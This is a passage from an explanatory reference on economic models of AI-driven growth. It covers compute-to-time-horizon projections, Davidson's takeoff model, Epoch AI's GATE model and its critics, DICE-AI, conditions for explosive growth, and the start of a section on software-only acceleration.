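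In their model, compute contributes in two ways. More training compute makes a model more capable directly, and more compute for experiments helps researchers find better algorithms. The second part uses the ideas equation from the first section, with experimental compute as research effort, so algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of a company's research compute, the result is

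growth rate of time horizon = γ·(1 + λ/β)·growth rate of compute

where γ is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute, with the same algorithms. If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to 14. Each further doubling then adds seven months to the delay, which is why harder tasks slip by more.

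Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, they project that agents would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80 percent success, the delay is seven years.

The evidence for the model is limited. Compute and time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did other factors, such as the number of researchers, so the trends can't show which one caused the progress. The paper tests one link by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same. A constant γ fits well, though there is some sign of diminishing returns among the largest models. Allowing for those returns lengthens the projected delays, from two years to seven for one-week tasks. Adding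 human researchers to the equation changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts time-horizon growth by about 45 percent.

The spending arithmetic implies a slowdown of roughly this size. If the AI companies' compute growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold a year, the model predicts that the time horizon would take a little more than twice as long to double. But the model assumes that experiments need compute and extra research labour can't replace it. If AI researchers could find better algorithms without more chips, capabilities could keep improving quickly even as compute growth slowed.

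## How do models connect compute to automation and output?

A modeller who wants to forecast GDP from a forecast of compute must also estimate how much compute AI needs to do a given share of people's work, and how much output rises when it does. Davidson's 2023 takeoff model and Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model include both relationships, and also let the extra output fund more compute. That makes them integrated assessment models, a term from climate economics for models in which a technical process and the economy affect each other.

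### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include everything the brain does at work, such as diagnosing a leak, but not physical tasks, such as turning a wrench. Davidson weights each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. He counts a task as automatable if firms could profitably adapt to using AI for it within a year and there are enough chips for AI to replace everyone who does it.

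He measures the distance between the two points by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × price-performance × spending on the run

His best guess was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 percent automation, but he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He expected that, without help from AI, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year at first, then 2.5-fold a year once the largest run could no longer take a rising share of the world's chips. At the average rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

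The full model adds further bottlenecks, which stretch this to 12 years, and feedback from automation, which shortens it to five. The feedback arises because AI does some of the research on chips and software, and because it raises GDP, which leaves more money for research and training runs. When Davidson drew all the inputs at random from ranges he considered plausible, the median fell to three years. A tenth of the draws gave less than 0.8 years, and another tenth more than 12.5.

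Effective compute has since grown faster than he assumed. The 14-fold annual growth estimated earlier for the largest training runs would close a 10,000-fold gap in three and a half years, even without help from AI. But training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. It is also hard to tell when the 20 percent point arrives. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that nobody can yet measure such shares directly.

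The full report also explains why GDP could lag far behind AI's abilities. In the model, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machines and technology are held fixed, because cognitive labour can't replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house.

### From investment to effective compute in GATE

The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), has three modules, which turn investment into effective compute, compute into automated tasks, and automated tasks into output.

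The first module uses the ideas equation from the start of this reference, with research spending in place of the number of researchers:

growth rate of H = θ·R^λ·H^(−β)

H is hardware efficiency (price-performance), R is annual spending on hardware research, and θ is a constant chosen so that the equation fits recent progress. Software efficiency, S, follows the same equation with its own values. By default, λ is 0.14 for both, while β is 0.08 for hardware and 0.32 for software. Hardware efficiency initially grows 27.5 percent a year and software efficiency 70 percent. Both rates are lower than the estimates in earlier sections of 49 percent for chip price-performance since 2023 and 180 percent for software.

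The model also sets a ceiling for both technologies. It multiplies each technology's growth rate by the remaining share of the distance to its ceiling, measured in orders of magnitude. The default ceiling for software is 10,000 times the 2025 level, although the paper's discussion of this parameter arrives at 100,000.

Suppose software has become ten times as efficient while research spending stayed the same. Diminishing returns slow efficiency growth from 70 to 34 percent a year. The ceiling on efficiency, now three factors of ten away instead of four, slows growth further, to 25 percent. Spending ten times as much on research would raise it only to 35 percent.

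Effective compute, C, then changes each year by

change in C = (growth rate of S)·C − 0.3·C + new chips·S

Better software improves every chip already installed, while better hardware improves only chips bought later. The model assumes that 30 percent of chips wear out each year. Starting from 100 units of effective compute, software progress adds 70 units over a year and wear removes 30, so the stock grows 40 percent before anyone buys a new chip.

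New chips cost more when the stock expands quickly, because factories and suppliers can't keep up. Economists call this an adjustment cost. If x is the year's new computing capacity as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply the normal price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

| New capacity, as a share of the existing stock | Price compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3× |
| 50% | 3.8× |
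| 100% | 10× |
| 230% | 53× |

The last row roughly matches the year to September 2025, when the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. Buyers paid less per unit of computing than the year before, rather than 53 times the normal price. The adjustment costs in GATE therefore look far too steep for an expansion that suppliers had some time to prepare for. For conventional capital, such as buildings and machines, the model uses a milder cost that rises with the square of investment.

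### Training a larger model or running it for longer

Developers can make an AI system more capable by training it with more compute, or by giving it more compute each time it runs, for example to try many solutions and keep the best. Running a trained model is called inference. GATE combines the two in one formula:

capability = C_T · ι^(1/m)

C_T is the effective compute in the largest training run, ι is how many times more inference compute the system uses than the minimum, and m sets the rate of exchange. The default m = 2 means that 100 times as much inference substitutes for ten times as much training. In the paper's example, a training run of 10^30 calculations with 100 times the inference is as capable as a run of 10^31:

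10^30 × 100^(1/2) = 10^31

Extra inference can replace only a limited amount of training. By default, ι is capped at 100,000, so extra inference can at most make a system as capable as one trained with 316 times as much compute.

Developers train a model once and can then copy it freely, but every task it performs requires inference compute. If a task calls for a training run ten times larger than the largest so far, AI can still do it with 100 times as much inference compute. The economic model therefore includes a trade-off between using chips for a larger training run, which reduces the inference compute needed for hard tasks, and using them to do more work now.

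GATE measures AI work in "digital workers", the number of people needed to do the same amount of a task. One digital worker needs 10^15 calculations a year on the easiest tasks, an estimate based on early software for reading printed characters. It needs 10^24 on the hardest, somewhat more than common estimates for the human brain. An H100 chip performs about 3×10^22 calculations a year. With 2025 software, one H100 could do the work of 30 million people on the easiest task, about 1,000 on a task of medium difficulty, and a thirtieth of a person on the hardest.

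### From effective compute to automated tasks

GATE ranks all tasks by difficulty and assumes that AI can already do 10 percent of them. The automated share stays at 10 percent until capability reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with the logarithm of capability, up to full automation at 10^36.5 calculations. That endpoint comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates partly on the human brain and on evolution. Users can set the endpoint anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

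The default threshold is a little above 10^30, and from there each tenfold increase in capability automates about 15 percent of all tasks:

| Tasks AI can do | Capability needed | Training run needed, with maximum inference |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, about to rise | 10^30.6 | 10^28.1 |
| 30% | 10^31.9 | 10^29.4 |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 10^30.7 |
| 100% | 10^36.5 | 10^34.0 |

The simulation starts in 2025, when the largest training run uses 5×10^25 FLOP. If effective compute kept growing 14-fold a year, the automated share would start to rise in early 2027 and reach 30 percent about a year later. A slowdown like the one discussed in the previous section would delay both.

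This curve is probably the weakest step between compute and output. Erdil and colleagues say they have only weak evidence for where it starts to rise, and they chose the straight line for simplicity. The curve also treats a task as a single step that AI either can or can't do, and it doesn't distinguish office work from physical work.

### From automated tasks to output

The third module is close to the Solow model:

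Y = A·X^0.65·K^0.35

K is conventional capital and X is the total labour input, which combines the work that people and AI do on every task. A stays constant, so AI can raise output only by adding labour. Users can also add a fixed input such as land, which the default leaves out. The formula for X is

X = (∫ x_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

where x_i is the amount of work on task i. The parameter ρ is another way to write the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ = 1/(1−ρ). The default ρ = −0.65 gives σ ≈ 0.61, so a shortage of work on some tasks holds back the total. The model's builders took this value from a review of studies that put σ between 0.45 and 0.87 for the US economy. But those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour, which needn't equal how easily one task replaces another.

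A simplified calculation shows where the growth comes from. Suppose the automated share rises from 10 to 30 percent, AI does practically unlimited amounts of the automated tasks, and conventional capital stays fixed. Output then rises by the following amounts:

| | People move to the remaining tasks | People can't change tasks |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.61, the default | 51% | 29% |
| σ = 0.17, the lowest GATE allows | 22% | 3% |

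With a very low σ, output still rises by a fifth if workers whose tasks AI takes over can move to the remaining tasks. With the default σ, output rises by more than a quarter even if nobody changes jobs. The gain nearly disappears only when σ is very low and workers can't move.

These are one-off gains, so the growth rate depends on how quickly they arrive. Moving from 10 to 30 percent takes a 20-fold increase in capability. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, this takes 14 months, and the resulting 51 percent gain is equivalent to economic growth of 43 percent a year. If effective compute grows threefold a year, economic growth is 16 percent a year, and at 1.5-fold it is 6 percent. Economic growth would also be about 6 percent a year, however fast compute grew, if firms took seven or eight years to put the new abilities to use.

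Once AI can do every task, growth stops accelerating and settles at a high, steady rate, because productivity (A) is constant. The same happens in the earlier example of a workforce that factories can build.

### The planner who chooses investment

In GATE, an imaginary planner runs an economy without companies, prices or wages. Each year, the planner decides how to divide world output among consumption, conventional capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and how to divide compute between training and inference. The planner knows in advance what the model's equations will produce and chooses the path that gives people the most satisfaction from consumption over time. Consumption counts for 5 percent less with each year of delay, and an extra dollar of consumption counts for less when people already consume more.

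The equations are too complex to solve exactly, so the software starts with a guess at all the decisions and adjusts it step by step until it stops improving. Epoch AI warns in its documentation that this search sometimes fails, and advises users who see a strange result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists.

These are some of the defaults that matter most:

| Parameter | Default | Range users can choose |
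|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 |
| Effective compute for full automation | 10^36.5 | 10^33–10^41 |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10% | 5–20% |
| Maximum software efficiency, compared with 2025 | 10,000× | 50×–100 million× |
| Maximum inference multiplier, ι | 100,000 | 1,000–10 million |
| Exponent in the chip adjustment cost | 4 | 3–5 |
| Capital's exponent, α | 0.35 | 0.2–0.6 |
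| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion |
| Discount rate for later consumption | 5% | 3–7% |

### What GATE projects

With these defaults, world output grows more than 20 percent a year by the time AI can do 30 percent of tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho. Growth passes 30 percent a year, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. They write that they hadn't expected such rapid growth so far from full automation. Growth typically still accelerated greatly when they tried much lower values of σ.

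Users can switch on three frictions that the default leaves out:

- Companies capture only part of the benefit of their research. The planner then believes that research is less productive than it is and spends less on it.
- Investors don't know how far automation will go. In the reported simulation, the planner sees a 50 percent chance that it will stop at 30 percent of tasks.
- People can't move to other tasks when AI takes over theirs.

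With all three included, output grows 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this to the fastest years of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

Under the second friction, the planner considers it possible that automation will stop at 30 percent. In the simulation, however, automation always reaches 100 percent, because Erdil and colleagues built the model to study a transition to full automation. The frictions can delay that transition, but they can't represent a world in which AI can never do some tasks.

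### Where the projections miss

GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, gives nearly $20 trillion a year and calls it unrealistic. The large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was $416 billion, about a sixtieth of $25 trillion.

The planner invests so much because AI eventually does all human work in the model, and workers worldwide earn around $50 trillion a year. Reaching that point even a few years sooner can justify a huge outlay. The planner invests this much even though rapid expansion is very expensive. With the model's starting values, spending 125 times as much on chips ($25 trillion instead of $200 billion) would buy only about four times as many.

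Potlogea and Ho tested whether the frictions explain the gap between modeled and actual investment. Letting companies capture only part of the benefit of research barely changed modeled investment in 2025. Adding investors' doubts reduced it from 24 to 15 percent of world output, still far above the actual level. They suggest other possible reasons, including expected regulation or taxes, the unknown cost of automating physical work, and investors' tendency to assume that things will stay normal, but they can't identify the main one. They take the result as at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

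That evidence looks weak because the planner knows exactly how much compute full automation takes, while the range of estimates offered to users spans a factor of 100 million. A real investor who spent a quarter of world output relying on the default estimate could find that full automation was still many years away. The friction for investors' doubts covers uncertainty about how far automation goes, but not about how much compute it takes.

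GATE also gives growth of 23 percent in 2027, nearly eight times the recent average of about 3 percent. Potlogea and Ho reject this as extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says in its documentation that all the outputs are conditional on the assumptions and aren't its own forecasts.

The model's error on investment doesn't by itself overturn the result for 30 percent automation. In the simplified calculation above, growth is still 16 percent a year if effective compute grows only threefold a year, which would require far less than $25 trillion. The result depends more on the automation curve, how fast firms adopt AI, and the assumption that software can do physical work. According to the launch post, AI would probably need robots and other equipment for many tasks, which the model doesn't include. In Davidson's model, by contrast, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only fourfold while machines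 stay fixed. In GATE, once AI can do every task, ten times as much labour with the same machines raises output 4.5-fold, and more labour raises it further without limit.

### Outside reviews and the authors' answers

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publication. He particularly praised its distinction between software that improves every chip and hardware that improves only new ones. To his knowledge, no earlier economic model had included this distinction, which matters for the timing of investment.

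Golub's most serious objection is to the constant σ, because the relationship between people and AI is likely to change as AI improves. A system that first makes an experienced employee more valuable by handling routine work may later supervise or replace the same person. A single fixed number can't capture that reversal, and Golub thought that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if σ changed over time or differed across the economy. The paper acknowledges this and cites the same research by Ide and Talamàs, but leaves a varying σ to later versions.

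Golub also objected to the idea that AI lets an economy accumulate labour. A digital worker is a running copy of a program, which someone can switch on or off, so the economy accumulates algorithms and chips instead. This disagreement is mostly about wording. Erdil and colleagues answer that the term is a metaphor and that other ways of writing the model would give similar predictions.

In GATE, a larger model can do a hard task with less inference, but Golub pointed out that the largest models usually cost the most per token. These can both be true if a larger model needs far fewer tokens, but he wanted the paper to explain how model size affects running costs and to support the explanation with evidence.

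He also criticized two omissions from the model. New tasks may appear for people as AI takes over old ones, which the paper acknowledges but doesn't model. The model also leaves out taxes, subsidies and competition between companies, and he wanted to see how these would change the planner's path. GATE's research friction assumes that companies do too little AI research because others share the benefits. Golub noted that companies also ignore the risks they impose on others, so it isn't obvious that they do too little.

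Other critics think GATE is far too conservative, especially near full automation. One of the two arguments Potlogea and Ho report from them is that A never rises in the model, so AI researchers make no discoveries outside chips and AI software, however many there are. Erdil and colleagues agree that this may make their estimates too low. They left the effect out partly because it would often produce hyperbolic growth, and their method of finding the best plan doesn't work in that case.

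The other argument concerns AI software research. In GATE, research spending limits how fast software improves, and with λ = 0.14, ten times the spending speeds up progress by just 38 percent. If AI could do the research, the same budget might buy vastly more of it. Software could then improve thousands of times over in a year while the rest of the economy hardly changed. According to Potlogea and Ho, GATE can produce software progress that fast only if the whole economy grows by roughly 1,000 percent a year, so in practice the model rules this scenario out.

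The two groups of critics are mostly talking about different periods. GATE leaves out robots and slow adoption and assumes certainty about the future, which makes it too fast in its first years. It also leaves out discoveries and self-improving software, which could make it too slow near full automation. These errors don't cancel out, because correcting both would delay the start and make the later acceleration sharper.

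### An integrated assessment model with slower growth

In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add an AI sector to DICE, a long-established model of the economy and the climate. In the resulting model, DICE-AI, the AI sector's output speeds up TFP growth, with diminishing returns as technology advances, and raises capital's share of income. DICE-AI includes AI's effect on technology, which GATE leaves out, but it does not include training runs, software efficiency or a curve relating compute to task automation.

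Growth rates in DICE-AI are also far lower than in GATE. Output per person grows 1.8 percent a year in 2100 without AI, 2.1 percent if AI resembles earlier information technology, and 4.1 percent if it resembles an industrial revolution. With weak climate policy, the planner in DICE-AI invests 3.3 percent of output in AI by 2100 in the information-technology case and 5.1 percent in the industrial-revolution case, compared with 24 percent in GATE in 2025.

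Ye and colleagues chose the slower growth in advance, so it isn't independent evidence against GATE. They set the model's parameters to match published estimates in one case and past industrial revolutions in the other, then examined how such growth would affect the climate. With weak climate policy, AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the slower case, and climate damage cancels about a fifth of AI's economic gains. In the faster case, AI adds 0.8°C and the damage cancels about a quarter of the gains. GATE doesn't include climate damage. Its only environmental limit is a cap on total computing of about 10^38 calculations a year, set by the heat that chips give off.

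## When would automation make growth keep accelerating?

The growth rate in GATE eventually settles because AI makes no discoveries outside computing. In other models, AI does research in every field, and growth can keep accelerating unless the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than AI increases research effort.

### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two ways growth can accelerate without limit. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises forever but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does under hyperbolic growth. A predicted "singularity" could be either type. Aghion and colleagues interpret the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction as Type II, and Ray Kurzweil's date of around 2045 as the start of a Type I explosion.

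Automating all production of goods is enough for Type I, as long as technology keeps improving. In the earlier example of an economy that manufactures its own AI workers, the combined stock of machines and AI workers grew 5 percent a year. If technology doubles and the investment rate stays the same, the stock grows 15 percent a year, and a second doubling raises that to 35 percent. The acceleration can still be slow. If technology improves 1.5 percent a year, the stock's growth rate takes about 84 years to rise from 5 percent to 30 percent.

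A Type II explosion requires machines that also do research. Better technology then raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines improve technology further. Aghion and colleagues show that machines don't have to do all the research if the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. If they do a share f of it, output explodes when

f / ((1−α)·β) > 1

Here β measures diminishing returns to research, and α is the share of goods production that machines do. (The original paper uses β for the automated share of research.) The condition comes from following the effects of a 1 percent increase in machines. Research effort rises by f percent, which eventually makes technology f/β percent better than it would have been. Reinvesting part of the extra output multiplies the gain by 1/(1−α). If output ends up more than 1 percent higher, the economy can build more extra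 machines than the 1 percent initially added, and each round is larger than the last.

If machines do half of research and half of goods production and β is 0.5, the left side is 2 and output explodes. But estimates of β for the US economy are about 3. With β = 3.1 and α = 0.4, the left side is only 0.54 even if machines do all the research. For it to reach 1, machines would also have to do 68 percent of goods production.

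### Adding software, hardware and output

Davidson and colleagues find a much lower threshold because AI runs on software and chips, and researchers have improved chips far more easily than technology in general. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes researchers in the others more productive.

When the number of chips is fixed, effective compute grows only through better software. AI does a share f_S of software research, and people do the rest. A 1 percent rise in effective compute raises research effort by f_S percent, which eventually makes software f_S/β_S percent more efficient. This raises effective compute again, and the cycle repeats. If f_S/β_S is 0.5, the first 1 percent leads to another 0.5 percent, then 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2 percent. If it is 0.9, the total is 10 percent. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the one before, and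 growth accelerates.

Hardware adds a second loop because the same AI workers can help design chips. This raises price-performance by f_H/β_H percent for each 1 percent increase in effective compute. Effective compute is the product of software and hardware, so their percentage gains add up. If the software loop returns 0.5 percent and the hardware loop 0.6 percent, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they return 1.1 percent, which is enough. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses the same addition rule, but it isn't independent support because it draws on mathematical work by two of the 2026 paper's authors.

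Two more feedback loops arise because some output is spent on chips. In the first, AI workers raise output directly by doing a share f_Y of the work people used to do to produce goods and services. In the second, they do a share f_A of research on all other technology, which makes the whole economy more productive. If the economy spends a constant share of output on chips, 1 percent more output eventually leads to 1 percent more chips.

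Growth accelerates if the four returns add up to more than 1:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1−α)·β_A) > 1

The symbols are:

- f_Y, f_S, f_H and f_A are the shares of people's tasks that AI has taken over in producing goods and services, software research, hardware research and all other research.
- β_S, β_H and β_A measure diminishing returns in the three kinds of research.
- α is capital's exponent in the production function, so 1−α is labour's share of income.

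The last term has the same form as Aghion and colleagues' condition. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives the intuition that a dollar spent on running AI must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

### How much automation the condition requires

With β_S = 1, β_H = 0.2, β_A = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, tasks count very differently depending on the sector:

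| Tasks that AI takes over | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | 1 |
| Software research | 1/1 = 1 |
| Hardware research | 1/0.2 = 5 |
| All other research | 1/(0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 |

If AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere, the weights add up to 7.54, so growth keeps accelerating when that share exceeds 1/7.54, or 13 percent. If AI takes over tasks only in software and hardware research, the threshold is 1/6, or 17 percent. In hardware research alone, it is 1/5, or 20 percent. Automating all software research and nothing else gives a weighted sum of exactly 1, the borderline between exponential and accelerating growth. Automating all research outside computing gives only 0.54, which is too low for growth to keep accelerating.

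According to the authors' column, automating a task in hardware research matters about ten times as much as automating one in goods production. With these values, it matters five times as much as automating a task in goods production and about nine times as much as automating one in research outside computing.

Automation raises growth well before the economy reaches the threshold, and raises it more steeply as the economy gets closer. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 percent of tasks would double long-run growth. In the simplified loops here, the figure is about 7 percent. Most of the way to the threshold, growth would be higher but steady, so an observer might not expect that automating a few more percent of tasks would make it keep accelerating.

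### Where the estimates of β come from

The values for hardware and the whole economy come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which measures research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. In the ideas equation with λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β equals the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves.

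The number of transistors on a computer chip grew 35 percent a year between 1971 and 2014, while research productivity in chips fell 7 percent a year, so β = 7/35 = 0.2. In the US economy from 1930 to 2015, TFP grew about 1.5 percent a year and research productivity fell about 5 percent a year, which gives a β above 3. The working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* estimates it at 3.4, and the published version at 3.1.

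Although β is much lower for chips than for the whole economy, research productivity fell faster in chips because the industry went through far more doublings, each only slightly harder than the last.

Estimates vary widely elsewhere. The working paper gives 4.5 to 7.2 for corn and 0.9 to 1.8 for publicly traded companies. These differences matter much less for the overall threshold than the value for hardware does:

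| Assumption changed | Automation needed in every sector |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| β_A = 1 instead of 3.1 | 12% |
| β_S = 2 instead of 1 | 14% |
| β_H = 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 20% |
| β_H = 1 instead of 0.2 | 28% |

There are good reasons to doubt that hardware's low β will carry over unchanged. The estimate is based on transistor density, but the model's β applies to price-performance. The estimate also covers a period in which engineers could keep shrinking transistors, and some experts think the current approach is nearing fundamental limits. Forethought starts from a return of about 5 for hardware research, equivalent to a β of 0.2, but assumes that only 60 percent of the inputs are human thinking. That lowers the return from full cognitive automation to 3. Under that assumption, reaching the 20 percent threshold for hardware research would mean automating a third of its cognitive work.

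Forethought then adjusts the return by rough judgement, doubling it to 6 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI, then cutting it to about 4 because improvements should get harder. It estimates about a 65 percent chance that AI-designed chips alone could sustain acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges the economy-wide estimate on different grounds. It links patents to US Census Bureau records on all American firms with employees. Patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a firm, a 1 percent increase in research spending was associated with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more near the end. Firms whose patent stocks grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and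 this relationship didn't weaken.

If patents are a good measure of ideas, slow growth may have causes other than scarcer ideas, such as regulation or weaker competition. Bloom and colleagues' method would wrongly attribute their effect to β. Fort and colleagues acknowledge, though, that patents cover only some ideas. For AI, a lower β_A strengthens the loop, but if something else prevents ideas from raising output, it could also limit the gains from AI research.

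### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

Under the values above, software research contributes 1 to the sum, hardware research 0.25, goods and services 0.05 and other research 0.03. The total of 1.33 is well above the threshold of 1, but three-quarters of it comes from software. If β_S were 1.5, the total would fall just below 1 and there would be no explosion. There is much less evidence on β_S than on chips.

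The six years start only once AI has taken over all software research, so the simulation doesn't predict a date. It also assumes that the tasks left to people never become a bottleneck.

### What the condition leaves open about timing

The condition shows whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly. For a single technology whose research AI does entirely, with chips fixed and λ = 1, the time until the equation reaches infinity is

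T = 1/((1−β)·g)

where g is the technology's growth rate at the start, compounded continuously. All the cases in this table satisfy the condition:

| β | Starting growth of 10% a year | Starting growth of 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 years | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 100 years | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 1,000 years | 100 years |

Davidson and colleagues likewise write in their column that, close to the threshold, output in their full model may take many decades to diverge.

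The historical data can't determine the timing either, because they give only the ratio of β to λ. That ratio is enough to tell whether the condition holds, but the time to a singularity depends on the difference between β and λ. Halving both would leave the ratio unchanged but double the time to a singularity.

Delays could also turn a Type II explosion into a Type I. Factories take years to build, and better chip designs help only once someone buys the new chips. If every feedback loop contained a fixed delay, growth could still accelerate without limit, but output would stay finite at every date.

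Forethought expects any acceleration to end in an S-curve, with growth slowing and then stopping as technology approaches physical limits. A sum of 1.33 today could therefore fall below 1 later. How much output grows before then depends on how far away the limits are, which the condition doesn't include.

### If people's tasks are hard to replace

The low thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1. If AI does 13 percent of tasks, each 1 percent increase in effective compute then raises total labour input by about 0.13 percent, however much AI labour there already is. If σ is below 1, this effect shrinks as AI labour grows, because labour for the tasks people still do remains scarce.

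Suppose AI does 13 percent of the tasks, people do the rest, and every task gets the same amount of labour. AI labour then grows tenfold while the number of people stays the same. With σ = 1, total labour input rises 35 percent. With σ = 0.5, it rises 13 percent, and no amount of AI labour could raise it by more than 15 percent. In this second case, a further 1 percent increase in AI labour raises the total by 0.015 percent, compared with 0.13 percent before the tenfold increase. If this happens in every sector, the sum in the condition drops from 1 to about 0.1, and the acceleration stops.

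The history of computing is hard to reconcile with σ = 1. Aghion and colleagues find that the fastest supercomputer of 2016 was about 10^11 times as fast as a British code-breaking computer of 1943. If computers had done a constant 5 percent of people's work throughout, the same equations imply that this speedup alone would have added about 1.7 percent a year to output, nearly all of the growth in US GDP per person. More plausibly, much of the extra speed went into calculations of little additional value. The studies behind GATE's default also put σ below 1, though for capital and labour rather than for tasks.

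A σ above 1 seems even less likely for research. Aghion and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, ordinary investment in machines would then produce explosive growth without any further automation.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important but argue that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Each newly automated task gives the growing supply of AI labour more useful work to do and lets people concentrate on the tasks that remain.

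How fast is fast enough? In the example with σ = 0.5, AI's share of tasks would have to rise as follows to keep the return on extra AI labour at its original level:

| AI labour, compared with the start | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| 1× | 13% |
| 10× | 32% |
| 100× | 60% |
| 1,000× | 83% |

If capacity to run AI agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes four and a half years. A somewhat slower rise in automation could be enough, because moving people to the remaining tasks also raises output. But stopping at the 13 percent threshold would no longer be enough to keep growth accelerating. AI would have to keep taking over tasks until it did most of them.

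Steady automation alone may not make growth accelerate. Aghion and colleagues examine a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year. With σ = 0.5 and a fraction of 5 percent, the effective research done by a fixed number of researchers grows 10 percent a year. If β is 3.1, technology then grows at a constant 3.2 percent a year, about twice the historical rate. For growth to accelerate, either the yearly fraction has to rise or machines have to take over all the essential tasks.

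The outcome therefore depends on how automation advances, which is harder to measure than chips or research spending. Davidson and colleagues describe the automated share as observable, a more optimistic view than the one in Davidson's 2023 takeoff report.

### Limits that remain after full automation

The difficulty of finding ideas is one bottleneck that can remain after AI replaces people. Human researchers have to learn more and more before they can contribute, and AI might largely escape that burden. But if the best ideas in a field have already been found, AI faces the same problem as people. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing in a pond, where AI may replace the fishermen but doesn't change which fish are there.

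Laws of nature also limit how much some tasks can improve. Computers have improved enormously, but power plants have become only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics caps their efficiency. If such a task is essential and hard to replace, it limits output even when machines do every task.

For the same reason, an explosion in AI's own abilities needn't make output explode. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI that improves its thinking without limit in an economy that also needs physical work. Output explodes only if AI can also improve physical technology without limit, or if physical tasks aren't essential.

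Their last objection is that automating only part of research could weaken the incentive to do the rest. Suppose machines do the first step of each innovation and people have to do the second. As machines get faster, new products replace old ones sooner, and the inventor has less time to profit from each. In the extreme case, the reward for human research falls to zero, people stop doing the second step, and innovation tapers off. Public funding could keep that research going, and the problem disappears if machines can do both steps.

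## Can AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Building more chips takes years, but a company can run better software on the chips it already has. An acceleration driven by software alone, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion, could happen much faster than one that also needs the hardware and output loops described in the previous section. To study whether it is possible, researchers hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether AI could improve its own software quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating.

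### The condition for acceleration

As the first section described, Ord puts AI labour into the ideas equation in place of research effort. That labour is the compute available to run AI, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A, so

growth rate of A = (C·A)^λ·A^(−β) = C^λ·A^(λ−β)

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which makes research 2^λ times as fast. But each further percentage improvement is 2^β times as hard to find. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising. Starting with more chips would make either outcome happen sooner but wouldn't change which one occurs.

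### Estimates of β for software

Researchers can't separate λ from β using historical data, so they estimate λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Growth accelerates if the ratio is above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied computer chess, Davidson and Houlden (2025) computer vision, and Ho and Whitfill (2025) both computer vision and language models.

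| Field | Source | λ/β | Range | β if λ = 1 | Growth rate after a tenfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.20 | 0.6× |
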